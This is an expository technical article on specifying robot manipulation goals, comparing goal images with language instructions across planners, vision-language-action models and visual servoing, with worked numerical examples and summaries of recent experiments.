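# Goal images and language instructions as ways to tell a robot what to do, and the problem of connecting the two

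## How a robot is given a goal

In robot manipulation, machines pick up, move and rearrange objects, usually with an arm and a gripper. Researchers long trained a separate controller for each robot, task and environment (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). A controller that can do many things also needs an input that tells it what to do now, commonly a goal image or an instruction. A goal image shows how the scene should look when the task, or a stage of it, is done. An instruction states the task in natural language.

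A robot arm stands behind a table that holds a cup, a plate and a spoon, with a camera to one side. Someone wants the cup on the plate. They could arrange the objects by hand, photograph the cup on the plate with the spoon beside it, put everything back, and give the robot the photograph. Or they could type "put the cup on the plate".

### Observation, action, policy

At each moment the robot receives an observation, o, which consists of one or more camera images, often with the robot's joint angles and how far its gripper is open. It responds with an action, a. For the robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Moving the cup takes a sequence of these actions.

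A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the policy picks again. The usual notation is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. Probabilities are more convenient than a single answer because there is often more than one good action, as when a robot arm can go around a spoon on either side.

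The policy π(a | o) selects an action a based only on the observation o, not on what anyone wants. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), also takes a goal g as input, so the same view of a table can lead to different actions. If g is "put the spoon on the plate", the arm should move toward the spoon. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a space of possible goals alongside the spaces of observations and actions, but the notation doesn't specify what form a goal takes. *MuST* (2025), which presents a controller for long manipulation tasks, uses one formula in which g is either a goal image or a language instruction.

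Goals given as states and goals given in words share a symbol but differ in what counts as success. In the basic goal-conditioned set-up described in *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of language-conditioned manipulation, the goal is a state the robot could be in, and the reward is 1 if the next state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) uses a looser criterion for goals in words, counting the task as complete when the state of the world matches the intent of the instruction. A program can check whether two states are equal, at least in a simulator, but checking intent takes a person or a model that stands in for one. The difference also affects training data. With hindsight relabelling, a researcher can treat any frame that a recorded robot happened to reach as the goal it was pursuing,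 but cannot so easily turn that frame into a sentence, as *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) points out.

### Acting directly, or searching first

Some controllers compute the action directly from the observation and the goal. The best-known current kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on web images and text that can answer questions about pictures, and is then trained further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed actions as text tokens, so it produced movements the same way it produced words. Its developers trained it on robot recordings and web data together to help it apply knowledge from the web to robot control.

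These networks are slow because they are large. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, runs at about six steps a second on a single consumer graphics card. Most recent manipulation VLAs therefore output a chunk of several future actions in one pass. π0, from 2024, computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and can send the robot up to 50 commands a second.

In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the goal g is normally a sentence. But OmniVLA, a navigation model, accepts a position, an image, a sentence or a combination of them. π0.7 also takes subgoal images, which show intermediate targets.

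A planner proposes candidate actions, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is nearest the goal. The predictions come from a world model, a term researchers define in different ways. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, found some definitions that require generated video and others based on predicting abstract representations. They see the common ground as an internal representation that captures how the environment changes and how actions affect it, which makes prediction possible. A planner especially needs the model to capture the effects of actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write such an action-conditioned model as a function from the current state and an action to a predicted next state. Given the current view of the table, the model outputs one future for "move left" and another for "move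 right".

A policy needs one pass through a network per decision, while a planner has to run its world model on many candidate plans. But a world model can in principle be used for new goals without losing what it has learned about how objects move. Zidan and colleagues describe this as an advantage over policies trained for a single reward. The advantage is smaller over a goal-conditioned policy, which also accepts new goals, though probably only ones that resemble its training data. Zidan and colleagues also identify model bias as the characteristic weakness of planners. Small prediction errors build up over a long predicted sequence, and the planner can end up choosing a future that looks best only because of those errors.

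The families have started to overlap. Some VLAs now predict future images or representations as well as actions, and a newer class, world-action models, predicts future observations and actions together.

### Latents and the planning cost

A planner needs a measure of nearness to choose the future nearest the goal. Comparing pixels is a poor measure because a shadow falling across the table changes thousands of pixel values even though no object has moved, while an image of a cup half off the plate may differ from the goal photograph in only a small patch.

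Most current systems therefore compare latents. A latent is the vector or grid of vectors that a neural network called an encoder produces to represent an image. The latent is often much smaller than the image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and Zidan and colleagues give 32 to 256 as typical for its latent. But a latent can also be larger than the image. The V-JEPA 2 encoder of Assran and colleagues turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 in total. The benefit comes from what the latent represents. The encoder is part of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of model that learns by predicting latents instead of pixels. This training favours the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over details like the exact position of every blade of grass.

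The distance between two latents is ordinary arithmetic. For the toy latents (2, 5) and (3, 1), the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences: 1 + 4 = 5. The squared distance adds up their squares: 1 + 16 = 17. If z_g is the latent of the goal photograph and ẑ_T is the latent that the world model predicts after a sequence of T actions, then

cost(a_1, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁

is a planning cost, a number that says how far an imagined future is from the goal and that the planner tries to make small. This is the version in Assran and colleagues, who call it an energy and minimise it in their robot planner, V-JEPA 2-AC. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses half the squared distance instead. Other costs are possible, and the planner's search need not change with them. The goal enters the computation only here, so a cost that misjudges "cup on plate" misdirects everything downstream.

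### Plan, act, look again

No world model is accurate enough for a robot to plan a whole task once and carry it out without checking the camera again. The standard remedy is model predictive control (MPC). The planner finds a sequence of actions over a short horizon that scores well on its objective, the robot executes only the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again from that picture. If the cup slips in the gripper, the next plan starts from the cup's new position.

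MPC replans as it goes, but each time it compares fixed sequences of actions, without accounting for what it will observe later. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each "up" or "down". Starting with "down" guarantees a reward of 20. Starting with "up" leads, with equal probability, to one of two places, one where the right next move is "up" and one where it is "down". The right move gives a reward of 30 and the wrong one gives nothing, so any fixed sequence that starts with "up" has an average reward of 15. A planner that compares fixed sequences therefore starts with "down", while a controller that accounted for seeing where it had landed would start with "up" and get 30 every time. In practice this limitation often does little harm, particularly where actions have fairly predictable results.

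The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for an action sequence with a low planning cost. It samples candidate sequences from a bell curve, computes the planning cost of each, keeps the few with the lowest cost (the elites), fits a new bell curve to them and samples again.

Suppose the gripper already holds the cup, level with the plate but 8 centimetres to the left of its centre, and the robot only has to decide how far right to move. Assume the world model is perfect, so each move's score is its distance from 8 centimetres, and lower is better. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. In each round, it draws six candidate moves and keeps the best three.

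| Round | Mean, standard deviation | Candidates (cm) | Costs | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 6 | −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, 11 | 15, 10, 7, 4, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 11 |
| 2 | 7, 2.9 | 3, 5, 7, 8.5, 9, 12 | 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 1, 4 | 7, 8.5, 9 |

The elites of round 1 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.9, which define the bell curve for round 2. After round 2 the mean is 8.2 and the standard deviation is 0.85. In two rounds, the search has narrowed from anywhere to within a few millimetres of the right answer, using only the candidates' costs. The planner of Assran and colleagues would return the final mean, 8.2. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, instead return the lowest-cost candidate from any round, here 8.5. They also set a minimum standard deviation, which keeps the search from narrowing to a single point.

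Real searches are bigger. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead with 256 candidates, 32 elites and four rounds, which comes to 1,024 predicted futures per decision.

The same experiment shows how much depends on the ranking of candidates. On two simulated walking and running bodies, the researchers replaced the first set of elites, which the model had chosen, with the candidates that tracked a target motion best in the simulator. The search then continued with the unaltered model, and in all 12 runs the sequence it finally selected tracked the motion more closely. An early ranking error affects more than one choice because it shifts the region from which later candidates come. The experiment measured motion tracking rather than distance to a goal image, but the mechanism belongs to CEM and should carry over. Extra sampling cannot repair a bad ranking, because it can only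 find futures that score even better on the wrong measure.

### A sentence in the same space as a picture

The cost in the last formula compares two latents from the same image encoder. An instruction such as "Put the cup on the plate" is text, so an image encoder cannot process it. A text encoder can turn the instruction into a vector, but if the two encoders were trained separately, their coordinates are unrelated, and the distance between a text vector and an image latent is meaningless.

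One remedy is to train the two encoders on pictures paired with text, so that a picture and a sentence with the same meaning get nearby vectors. This is representation alignment. The usual measure of "nearby" in such a shared space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the sentence has the vector (4, 3) and a photograph of the cup on the plate has (3, 4). Their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A photograph of a bare table at (−3, 4) scores 0. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves it at 0.96, although the straight-line distance to the sentence grows from 1.4 to 5.4. A planner could use one minus this similarity as its planning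 cost, provided its world model predicts latents in the shared space.

In AI safety, "alignment" also means making an AI system act as people intend. This is a separate problem, since a robot whose encoders perfectly match images of cups and plates with the words for them may still knock a spoon onto the floor while moving the dishes. Assran and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for connecting their video encoder to a large language model to answer questions about videos, but their robot planner still takes its goals as pictures.

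## What a picture fixes and what a sentence leaves open

A photograph of the cup on the plate shows many details that are not part of the request, such as the position of the robot arm, the angle of the spoon, the direction of the light, and the camera's viewpoint. The instruction "Put the cup on the plate" specifies none of these. It also leaves open where on the plate the cup should stand and which way the handle should point, both of which the photograph shows.

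### A point and a set

Let s be the physical state of the scene, meaning the position of every object and the pose of the arm. Let c be the viewing conditions, such as the lighting and the camera's position. The camera produces an image o = h(s, c). A goal image is a single value of o, while an instruction ℓ corresponds to a set S_ℓ of acceptable end states. For the cup, the set contains every state in which the cup rests on the plate, wherever the spoon and the arm are.

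The two forms of goal therefore lead to different planning costs. If s_g is the state in the goal photograph and d measures the distance between states, then

cost from the picture = d(s, s_g)

cost from the sentence = the smallest d(s, s′) over all s′ in S_ℓ

The cost defined by the sentence is zero everywhere inside the set S_ℓ. This cost is an ideal because nobody can write out S_ℓ for a real kitchen, but a toy example shows how it behaves. Suppose an encoder ignores the lighting and recovers three distances exactly, and the planner adds them up. In the photograph, the cup is at the centre of the plate and the gripper is at the table's edge. A cup counts as on the plate if it is within 7 centimetres of the centre.

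| Imagined future | Cup to plate's centre (cm) | Spoon to its place in the photo (cm) | Gripper to its place in the photo (cm) | Cost from the picture | Cost from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate, gripper still above it | 2 | 0 | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Cup beside plate, gripper at table's edge | 14 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Cup on plate, spoon on the floor | 2 | 60 | 1 | 63 | 0 |

Most people would prefer the cup on the plate with the gripper still above it to the cup beside the plate, which is a failure. Comparing outcomes with the picture ranks the failure higher, because the gripper's position counts as much as the cup's. Using the sentence instead corrects that mistake, but an outcome with the spoon on the floor then counts as equally good. An over-specified goal penalises outcomes the person would accept, and an under-specified goal accepts outcomes the person would reject.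 *VLM-TDP* (2025), which steers a manipulation policy with planned trajectories, lists irrelevant background and extraneous objects among the drawbacks of goal images.

In practice, an encoder that maps images of the same scene under different lighting to nearby latents turns the goal from a single point into a small region. But training determines the shape of that region, and the user can't choose it. An encoder that ignores which way a cup's handle points helps with "put the cup on the plate", but makes it impossible to ask for the handle on the left. A user could mark the parts of the photograph that matter, but the marks would add information that the photograph lacks.

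A picture is a single point in observation space, but it corresponds to every physical state that would look the same from that camera, so it can under-specify a goal too. A photograph of a closed drawer fits both a drawer with the spoon inside and an empty one.

### Requests that suit one form badly

"Put the cup anywhere except on the plate" allows the cup to go almost anywhere on the table. Any photograph of an acceptable result shows the cup in one particular spot, and a robot that follows the photograph will move the cup there even if it was already off the plate. "Put any cup on the plate" is easier to express with photographs, because a person could take one per cup and let the planner use whichever is nearest. Three cups would require three photographs, and adding a free choice among four plates would raise the number to twelve, though the sentence would be only slightly longer.

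Conditional instructions are even harder to express with goal images. "If the cup is dirty, put it in the sink; otherwise, put it on the plate" makes the goal depend on what the robot finds. Two photographs can show the two outcomes, but the rule for choosing between them has to be given separately, in words or in a program.

Some instructions also restrict how the robot acts. Formally, such an instruction specifies a set of whole trajectories, and an ordinary end-state goal is the special case where only the last state matters. A full glass looks the same after a slow pour and a fast one, so no single photograph can specify "pour slowly". *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes the robot's program and a person corrects it in words. One of the paper's examples is "close the gripper slowly so the baseball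 doesn't slip". A series of subgoal pictures could show the gripper's route to the ball, but without timings it would not show the speed.

An instruction can specify how to do a task, but a robot may not follow that part of it. Chen and colleagues report that vision-language-action models, asked to close a drawer by pushing it, sometimes grasped its lip, which kept the drawer from closing fully.

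A sentence can also specify things that are hidden in a photograph of the final scene, such as the contents of the drawer in "Put the spoon in the drawer and close it". It can describe the current scene too. In another task from Chen and colleagues, the instruction includes the fact that a banana is under a cloth, then tells the robot to drop the cloth aside and put the banana on a plate. A photograph of the banana on the plate wouldn't show where to find it. Even with this information, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, failed all ten attempts, and its predecessor π0 completed one. ARCHITECT completed eight, after up to five rounds of human correction.

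The instruction "Fold the shirt neatly" leaves the robot to work out where the sleeves go, how wide the result should be and how much creasing is too much. A person could write all that down, but a picture shows it at once. But the picture also includes details that are irrelevant to the task. If it shows a small blue shirt and the robot has a large white one, someone or something has to determine which features of the pictured shirt make it well folded.

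### Side effects

A robot can satisfy the instruction "put the cup on the plate" even if it knocks a spoon onto the floor. People who give that instruction also expect the robot to leave everything else alone, but they don't say so, and a planner that scores only the cup has no term for that expectation. A goal photograph provides one because it shows the spoon in its original place.

An experiment with instructions shows what can go wrong without such a term. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested world-action models in simulation, including on requests to put a cube behind a bowl. In one run, the robot moved the bowl instead, which left the cube behind it. The scoring program checked the arrangement but not which object had moved, so it counted this as a placement. A goal image from a fixed camera would have shown the bowl where it started, so moving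 the bowl would have raised the cost.

The protection covers only what the camera can see at the end, so it misses a crack in the underside of the plate or a spoon that the arm knocked over and then put back. The penalty also depends on how much a change alters the latent, which may have little to do with how much people mind the change, so a small puddle next to a laptop could be penalized less than a spoon at the wrong angle.

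A photograph also penalises changes that people welcome. If someone takes the spoon to stir their tea, the robot can match the photograph more closely by fetching it back. A related problem is that the goal picture itself can contain changes nobody requested, such as an object that has drifted or appeared from nowhere. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) found that such changes misled a robot policy. The study scored computer-made goal pictures on 15 properties and compared the scores with how often the policy succeeded when it followed the pictures. Showing the right object in the right final state correlated with success at about 0.9, while photorealism had a correlation of about zero.

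### Obtaining, checking and labelling goals

A person can type an instruction for a task that nobody has ever done, but a photograph of the finished scene normally exists only once someone has done the task. To photograph a laid table, for example, the user must first lay it by hand, which is the job they wanted the robot to do. This is reasonable when the same arrangement recurs, as with a table that someone lays the same way every evening. For a new task, the user can instead edit a photograph of the current scene or have a model generate the goal picture from an instruction. If a model generates the picture, the user is still specifying the task in language.

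With a picture, a program can check success by comparing the distance with a threshold, but this check has the same faults as the distance. In the toy table, a threshold of 20 would pass the cup beside the plate and reject the cup on it. For sentences, a simulator can run a test that a programmer has written for each goal. Abbas and colleagues' test for a stable placement required the requested relation to hold for one continuous second, with the object supported, moving at less than 2 centimetres a second and clear of the gripper.

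Even so, such a test requires decisions that the wording of a request doesn't settle. The models reached a stable placement at some point in 43.2% of runs, but the placement still held at the end in only 21.8%, because the robots kept moving after they succeeded. For three of the twelve goals, the relation already held before the robot moved. The experimenter has to choose whether to count these runs, and that choice can halve the reported success rate.

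Goal images are clearly easier to obtain as training labels than sentences, because hindsight relabelling supplies them without human annotation. This is useful when only some of the data has language labels. *Octo* (2024), an open robot policy that accepts either a goal image or an instruction, was trained on 800,000 robot trajectories from 25 datasets, some of which had no language labels. A random future frame served as the goal image. During training, either the image or the instruction was randomly removed, so the policy learned to work with one alone. For recordings without an instruction, the image was always used.

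Language labels are becoming easier to produce because models can now write them. Chatterjee and colleagues had a video-language model produce instructions for recordings that lacked them. But labels that are easy to produce can also lack detail. According to *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026), the instruction in most language-conditioned policies serves mainly as a task identifier, a short phrase such as "pick up the apple". A policy can do well on such data by telling the recorded tasks apart, without learning much about what individual words contribute. The paper also reports training policies on four kinds of more detailed caption and finding that the kind of caption mattered as much as having one.

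### How quickly people can state a goal

*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms from the user's side. In its interface, a person drags objects around a picture of a kitchen, and each change becomes a step on a timeline. Ten people each used both this interface and a text version of it, in varied order, to instruct a robot in four simulated kitchen tasks, such as sorting fruit and washing dishes.

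A task took 110.8 seconds on average with pictures and 363.9 with text. People made 2.26 errors per task with pictures and 2.55 with text, a difference well within chance. Those writing text left out more necessary steps, 2.0 compared with 1.26 for pictures. They were also less confident that a robot would understand them, rating this 4.7 out of 7 compared with 6.4 for pictures.

The two groups of instructions had to convey the same steps, but the picture format had advantages. Dragging a potato set its exact position, which people writing text had to describe. The picture timeline also showed where each object was, while people writing text had to remember. One participant compared writing the text to "a game of blindfolded chess". Mahadevan and colleagues call their comparison of the two forms the best case for pictures and the worst case for text, since participants had to type every step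 separately. If a system could expand "wash the dishes" into steps, the gap might shrink a great deal or even reverse.

The main study also did not test whether a robot could use the results. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a language model the pictures without captions and had it write robot code, ten times for each of four tasks. The model was right all ten times on each of two simple fruit-sorting tasks, and eight and seven times on two harder ones. When there were duplicate items, the code often used the first one, and sometimes it moved objects that the user had left alone because the model had detected changes that weren't there. A picture shows the end state without ambiguity, but the reader must still work out how it differs from the present state. Similarly, the interface adds a caption to each step because it may otherwise be unclear whether an orange dragged over a bowl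 is in it or in front of it.

### The same robot with each form of goal

*Octo* (2024) made an early direct comparison. On tasks with the WidowX, a small robot arm, its policy's success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with language instructions. The project page gives a rate of 0.50 for instructions, so the rate for goal images would be about 0.63 if the gain is relative, or 0.75 if it is in percentage points. The experiment was small and used only one robot, and the images and instructions didn't carry the same information. The developers say goal images probably provide more information about how to do the task. This supports giving robots richer goals, but it doesn't show that a picture is a better format for the same content.

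In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried harder to separate content from format. Their system, Point-VLA, takes a short command such as "pick up" together with the first camera image, on which someone has drawn a box around the target. They fine-tuned π0.5 to use this input and compared the resulting model with a text-only version on six tasks chosen because the target is hard to describe. The targets included the egg in row 2, column 3 of a tray and one of eight identical bottles. They ran 30 trials in each of 12 scenes and let the robot retry twice. Average success was 32.4% with text alone and 92.5% with the box.

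For the targets that language can describe, they give summary figures of 25% for text and 95% for pointing, and argue that both versions had the same information. Their evidence is that strong vision-language models, given the same descriptions, located the right target about 60 to 70% of the time. So the descriptions were usable, but the models still missed the target about a third of the time, which suggests that the text was at least harder to decode than a box.

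A better control replaced the drawn box with its coordinates, written into the instruction as numbers.

| Task (success, %) | Description in words | Box coordinates as text | Box drawn on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg from a given slot | 10 | 70 | 86.7 |
| Same, tray shifted during the attempt | 13 | 37 | 80 |
| One bottle among identical ones | 43.3 | 83 | 94.3 |
| Placing on a bare tabletop | 30 | 73 | 95 |

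When nothing moved, the coordinates closed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap, so most of the benefit came from giving the location precisely and less from giving it visually. The drawn box had a much larger lead over the coordinates when the tray moved, but the two may not provide equal information there either. Coordinates go out of date when the tray shifts, while a box on the first image still shows which slot the user meant.

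In Point-VLA, the box marks what to act on and the word "pick" specifies what to do with it, so the user doesn't have to provide a picture of the finished scene, as a goal-image system would require. This avoids most of the over-specification described above. For some of its policies, *MolmoB0T* (2026) similarly lets the user add points on the first frame to make the instruction less ambiguous. A picture of the object without its location is much less useful. Yu and colleagues also tested a model that received cropped pictures of the target mixed into the text. It scored 86.7% on unfamiliar objects, against 57.5% for text alone, but only 33.3% on the identical bottles, below the text version, where a crop of one bottle matches all eight.

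In *GIFT*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a goal picture could make the sentence unnecessary. They added the picture as an extra input to CogACT, a VLA that had learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data.

| Input to the policy (success, %) | Grasping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image and instruction | 80.8 | 15.0 |
| Camera image, instruction and goal picture | 86.9 | 43.1 |
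| Camera image and goal picture | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result of zero mostly reflects how the researchers built the policy, rather than a limit of pictures. They froze nearly all of a network that had always received an instruction, then took the instruction away, and fine-tuning became unstable. *Octo* can run on goal images alone because its developers randomly removed the sentence throughout training. The result does show that a picture can't simply replace the sentence in an existing VLA, at least not with brief fine-tuning.

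Adding a goal picture raised stacking success from 15.0% to 43.1%, even though the user had provided nothing new, since a separate model made each picture from the starting image and the instruction. Chatterjee and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, where policies with visual goals beat text-only ones on chains of one to five tasks. A richer signal from the user can't explain the difference in either case. More likely, the image model used information from its training to determine what the sentence meant in that particular scene, including which object should move and where, so the policy no longer had to.

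A goal picture doesn't help if the robot lacks the skill to produce the result it shows. In Fang and colleagues' tests, another VLA, OpenVLA, never succeeded at opening a drawer and putting an apple inside, with or without the goal picture.

### One goal in several wordings

Comparing two sentences that mean the same thing removes the problem of unequal information. In the October 2026 experiment by Abbas and colleagues, each of twelve goals had three wordings. For a mustard bottle and a box of raisins, one wording asked the robot to move the bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box", another so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle", and the third was a short direct command. The experiment tested every wording from the same eight starting positions with each of three models, for a total of 864 runs.

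Describing the relation from the raisin box's side lowered the rate of stable placements by an average of 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). For this one mustard goal, successes fell from 20 in 24 runs to 2. But when the cube had to go behind the bowl, the wording from the bowl's side worked better, so there is no simple rule for users to learn.

Part of the trouble is that a model can misread the sentence. The researchers tested the models' language components on ten of the goals, using text alone. The text encoder of FLUX 3 Action interpreted all ten correctly when the sentence described the moving object's position, but only four when it described the other object's. In all six errors it reversed the relation, for example by taking left for right. The language component of Cosmos3 Nano got all ten right under both wordings, yet the complete model still did worse when the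 sentence described the other object's position. Adding camera images caused some misreadings in Nano, which may partly explain the worse performance, though the researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test of π0.5 in July 2026, with a real robot, an apple and a pan. They kept the apple's position fixed and changed only the instruction. The policy always succeeded with "Put the red apple in the pan" and with the bare phrase "apple on pan". It always failed with "Onto the pan, place the apple" and with a version full of typing errors. It met every goal condition with a rambling instruction of about forty words but failed with one of fifteen, so length didn't explain the failures. It also failed with an instruction that contained everything in a successful one and added how to approach and when to let go.

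ARCHITECT succeeded with almost all of these wordings, including the inverted one and the one with typing errors. Its language model could evidently interpret the sentences, so they contained enough information and π0.5 failed to use it. The researchers also tried "Put the apple away" and "Move the apple", and π0.5 failed with both. The intended result was still the apple in the pan, but "Move the apple" allows any new position. When an instruction allows many results and only one counts as success, the score partly measures guessing. The criticism of π0.5 still holds, because with "Put the apple away" the arm moved about at random without going for the apple.

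### What people don't say

Instructions from real users are often less complete than those in a benchmark. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 750 instructions by showing 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asking what they would tell another person to do. Xu and Wu then broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and measured how much of this information the instructions contained.

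For tasks with one event, people wrote 9.1 words on average and mentioned 95% of the components. For tasks with three or more events, they wrote 15.8 words but mentioned 74%. The share of components they named directly, without relying on the listener to look at the scene, fell from 89% to 27%. They also stopped listing the separate movements. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" is natural to say to a person, who can see which objects are yellow and will pick them up one by one.

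Xu and Wu measured how such omissions affected success on 120 simulated tasks, using instructions that deliberately differed in the information they gave. They ran each combination of task and instruction ten times. π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction spelled everything out. Its success rate fell by 2.8 points when the instruction used a description that the robot had to resolve by looking, and by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the references. Stating the desired outcome instead of the action lowered the rate by 4.5 points, while stating a broader intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour, lowered it by 15.2. Grouping several movements into one phrase lowered it by 7.6 to 10.4 points on the tasks where this was possible.

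A sentence that describes the outcome and omits the action is the closest language comes to a goal photograph. Such wording lowers performance only slightly, which suggests that the missing verb isn't a picture's main weakness, although Xu and Wu didn't test pictures. For someone who wants the objects sorted by colour, a photograph of the sorted bins would show every object and destination that the sentence leaves out. It would also fix the order of the objects in each bin, and someone would have to produce it first.

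Robots can fail even with complete instructions, and Xu and Wu raised success rates without adding any information about the goal. They took fully explicit commands for multi-step tasks and gave them to the robot one at a time instead of in a single prompt. Success rates rose for all three policies they tested, with π0-FAST going from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its home position between commands added another 11.8 percentage points for π0.5.

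## Planning towards a target picture by predicting video, 1979 to 2022

Robots could move towards a target view decades before they could predict video, using a technique called visual servoing. A controller repeatedly compares the camera's current view with the target view and moves the robot to reduce the difference. One of the earliest papers on the technique came from the research institute SRI International in 1979.

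### Steering by image features

The controller compares features instead of whole images. An engineer picks the features in advance, typically the image coordinates of a few points, such as the corners of a box. If s is the list of current coordinates and s* the list of desired ones, the error is e = s − s*. With the camera mounted on the robot's hand, any movement of the hand shifts the features across the image. The interaction matrix, L, describes how fast each feature shifts for each way the camera can move or turn. The controller uses an estimate of this matrix, L̂, in reverse, to find the camera velocity v that shrinks the error:

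v = −λ L̂⁺ e

Here λ is a positive number that sets the speed, and L̂⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. *Visual servo control, Part I* (Chaumette and Hutchinson, 2006) describes this as the basic design of most visual servo controllers.

Suppose the camera looks down at a plate whose centre appears at column 240 of the image and should appear at column 200, so e = 40. Moving the camera 1 centimetre to the right shifts the plate 10 pixels to the left, so L = −10. With λ = 0.5 per second, the camera starts moving right at 2 centimetres a second and slows as the error shrinks by about 39% each second. If the engineer misjudges the camera's height and sets L̂ to −20, the camera moves half as fast but still arrives. If someone mounts the camera upside down without changing L̂, the camera moves away from the target.

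The matrix depends on the camera's lens and mounting and on the distance to each feature, which a single image doesn't give. According to *DURableVS* (2022), most servoing methods therefore rely on calibrating both the cameras and the model of the robot's joints, although some estimate the relation between joint movements and image features directly. *Learning Stable Dynamical Systems for Visual Servoing* (2022) explains that even a good estimate guarantees convergence only near the target. The controller also has to match features between the current view and the goal view, and *Learning View and Target Invariant Visual Servoing for Navigation* (2020) describes how this fails when the two overlap too little.

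Moving a cup is harder because the interaction matrix describes how the image changes when the camera moves, not how the cup responds to being pushed. The cup stays put until the gripper touches it, then slides, turns or tips over, depending on its weight, the friction and the point of contact.

### Learning what a push does

Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, considered standard servoing generally unable to handle such pushing, because contact is abrupt and the physics of an unfamiliar object is unknown. They trained a network to predict the effects of a push, using unlabelled video of 50,000 pushing attempts. Ten robot arms, each with a bin of 10 to 20 objects in front of it, made these attempts with randomly chosen movements.

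The result was an action-conditioned world model that predicts camera images. It takes the two latest images, the gripper's recent positions and a series of planned movements. To predict the next frame, it estimates probabilities for where the pixels in each part of the image will go and shifts the existing pixels accordingly. It was trained by comparing its predicted frames with recorded ones, so it learned about motion without labels showing which pixels had moved.

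The user set the goal by clicking on a pixel of an object and then on the place where that pixel should end up, rather than by supplying a goal image. The user could request a rotation with two such pairs that moved the ends of an object in opposite directions. Some earlier systems had used goal images with small learned representations, but Finn and Levine noted that researchers had demonstrated those systems only on simple synthetic images or without new objects.

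Because the model predicts how pixels move, a planner can track the clicked pixel through the predicted frames. Suppose each push moves the cup's pixel one place to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. After two pushes, the pixel is two places to the right with probability 0.64, one place to the right with probability 0.32, and still at the start with probability 0.04. If the target is two places to the right, this plan scores 0.64.

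The planner used the cross-entropy method to search for the plan with the highest score. It ran four rounds of 40 candidates before the first movement and one round of 20 afterwards, to keep up with the arm. Each plan held a single command constant for about 800 milliseconds, but the robot got a new command roughly every 200 milliseconds.

Finn and Levine tested the system on ten pushing tasks with objects that were not in the training data. The images were 64 pixels wide.

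| Method | Mean distance from the target (pixels) |
|---|---|
| Before any movement | 5.10 |
| Random movements | 4.05 |
| Gripper moves to the target position | 3.79 |
| Gripper moves along the line from object to target, with replanning | 3.19 |
| Planning with the video model | 2.52 |

Planning halved the initial distance, while the best simple rule reduced it by 37%. Results varied widely between tasks, so this is modest evidence that planning works better. But both rules that steered the gripper required the camera's position relative to the hand. The video model, which was trained on data from ten robots with cameras at different angles, did not. Finn and Levine also wanted to find out whether a model trained on raw video had learned anything useful about objects, as it apparently had, rather than to find the best way to push them.

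This score cannot rank plans when none of them can reach the target. If the target in the example is three places away, no plan of two pushes can reach it, so every plan scores zero. *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (2017) replaced the probability of arrival with the expected distance to the target, added up over the steps of the plan. After the two pushes the expected distance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 1.4, compared with 3 for doing nothing, so pushing gets the better score.

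### From clicked points to goal images

Goal images entered this line of work as a supplement to clicking. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) combined several earlier papers into one system and addressed the problem of losing track of the clicked point. A planner that replans needs the point's current position, but tracking can fail when the arm passes in front of the object. In Finn and Levine's system, the tracked point sometimes jumped from the object to the arm, and the planner then moved the arm to the target.

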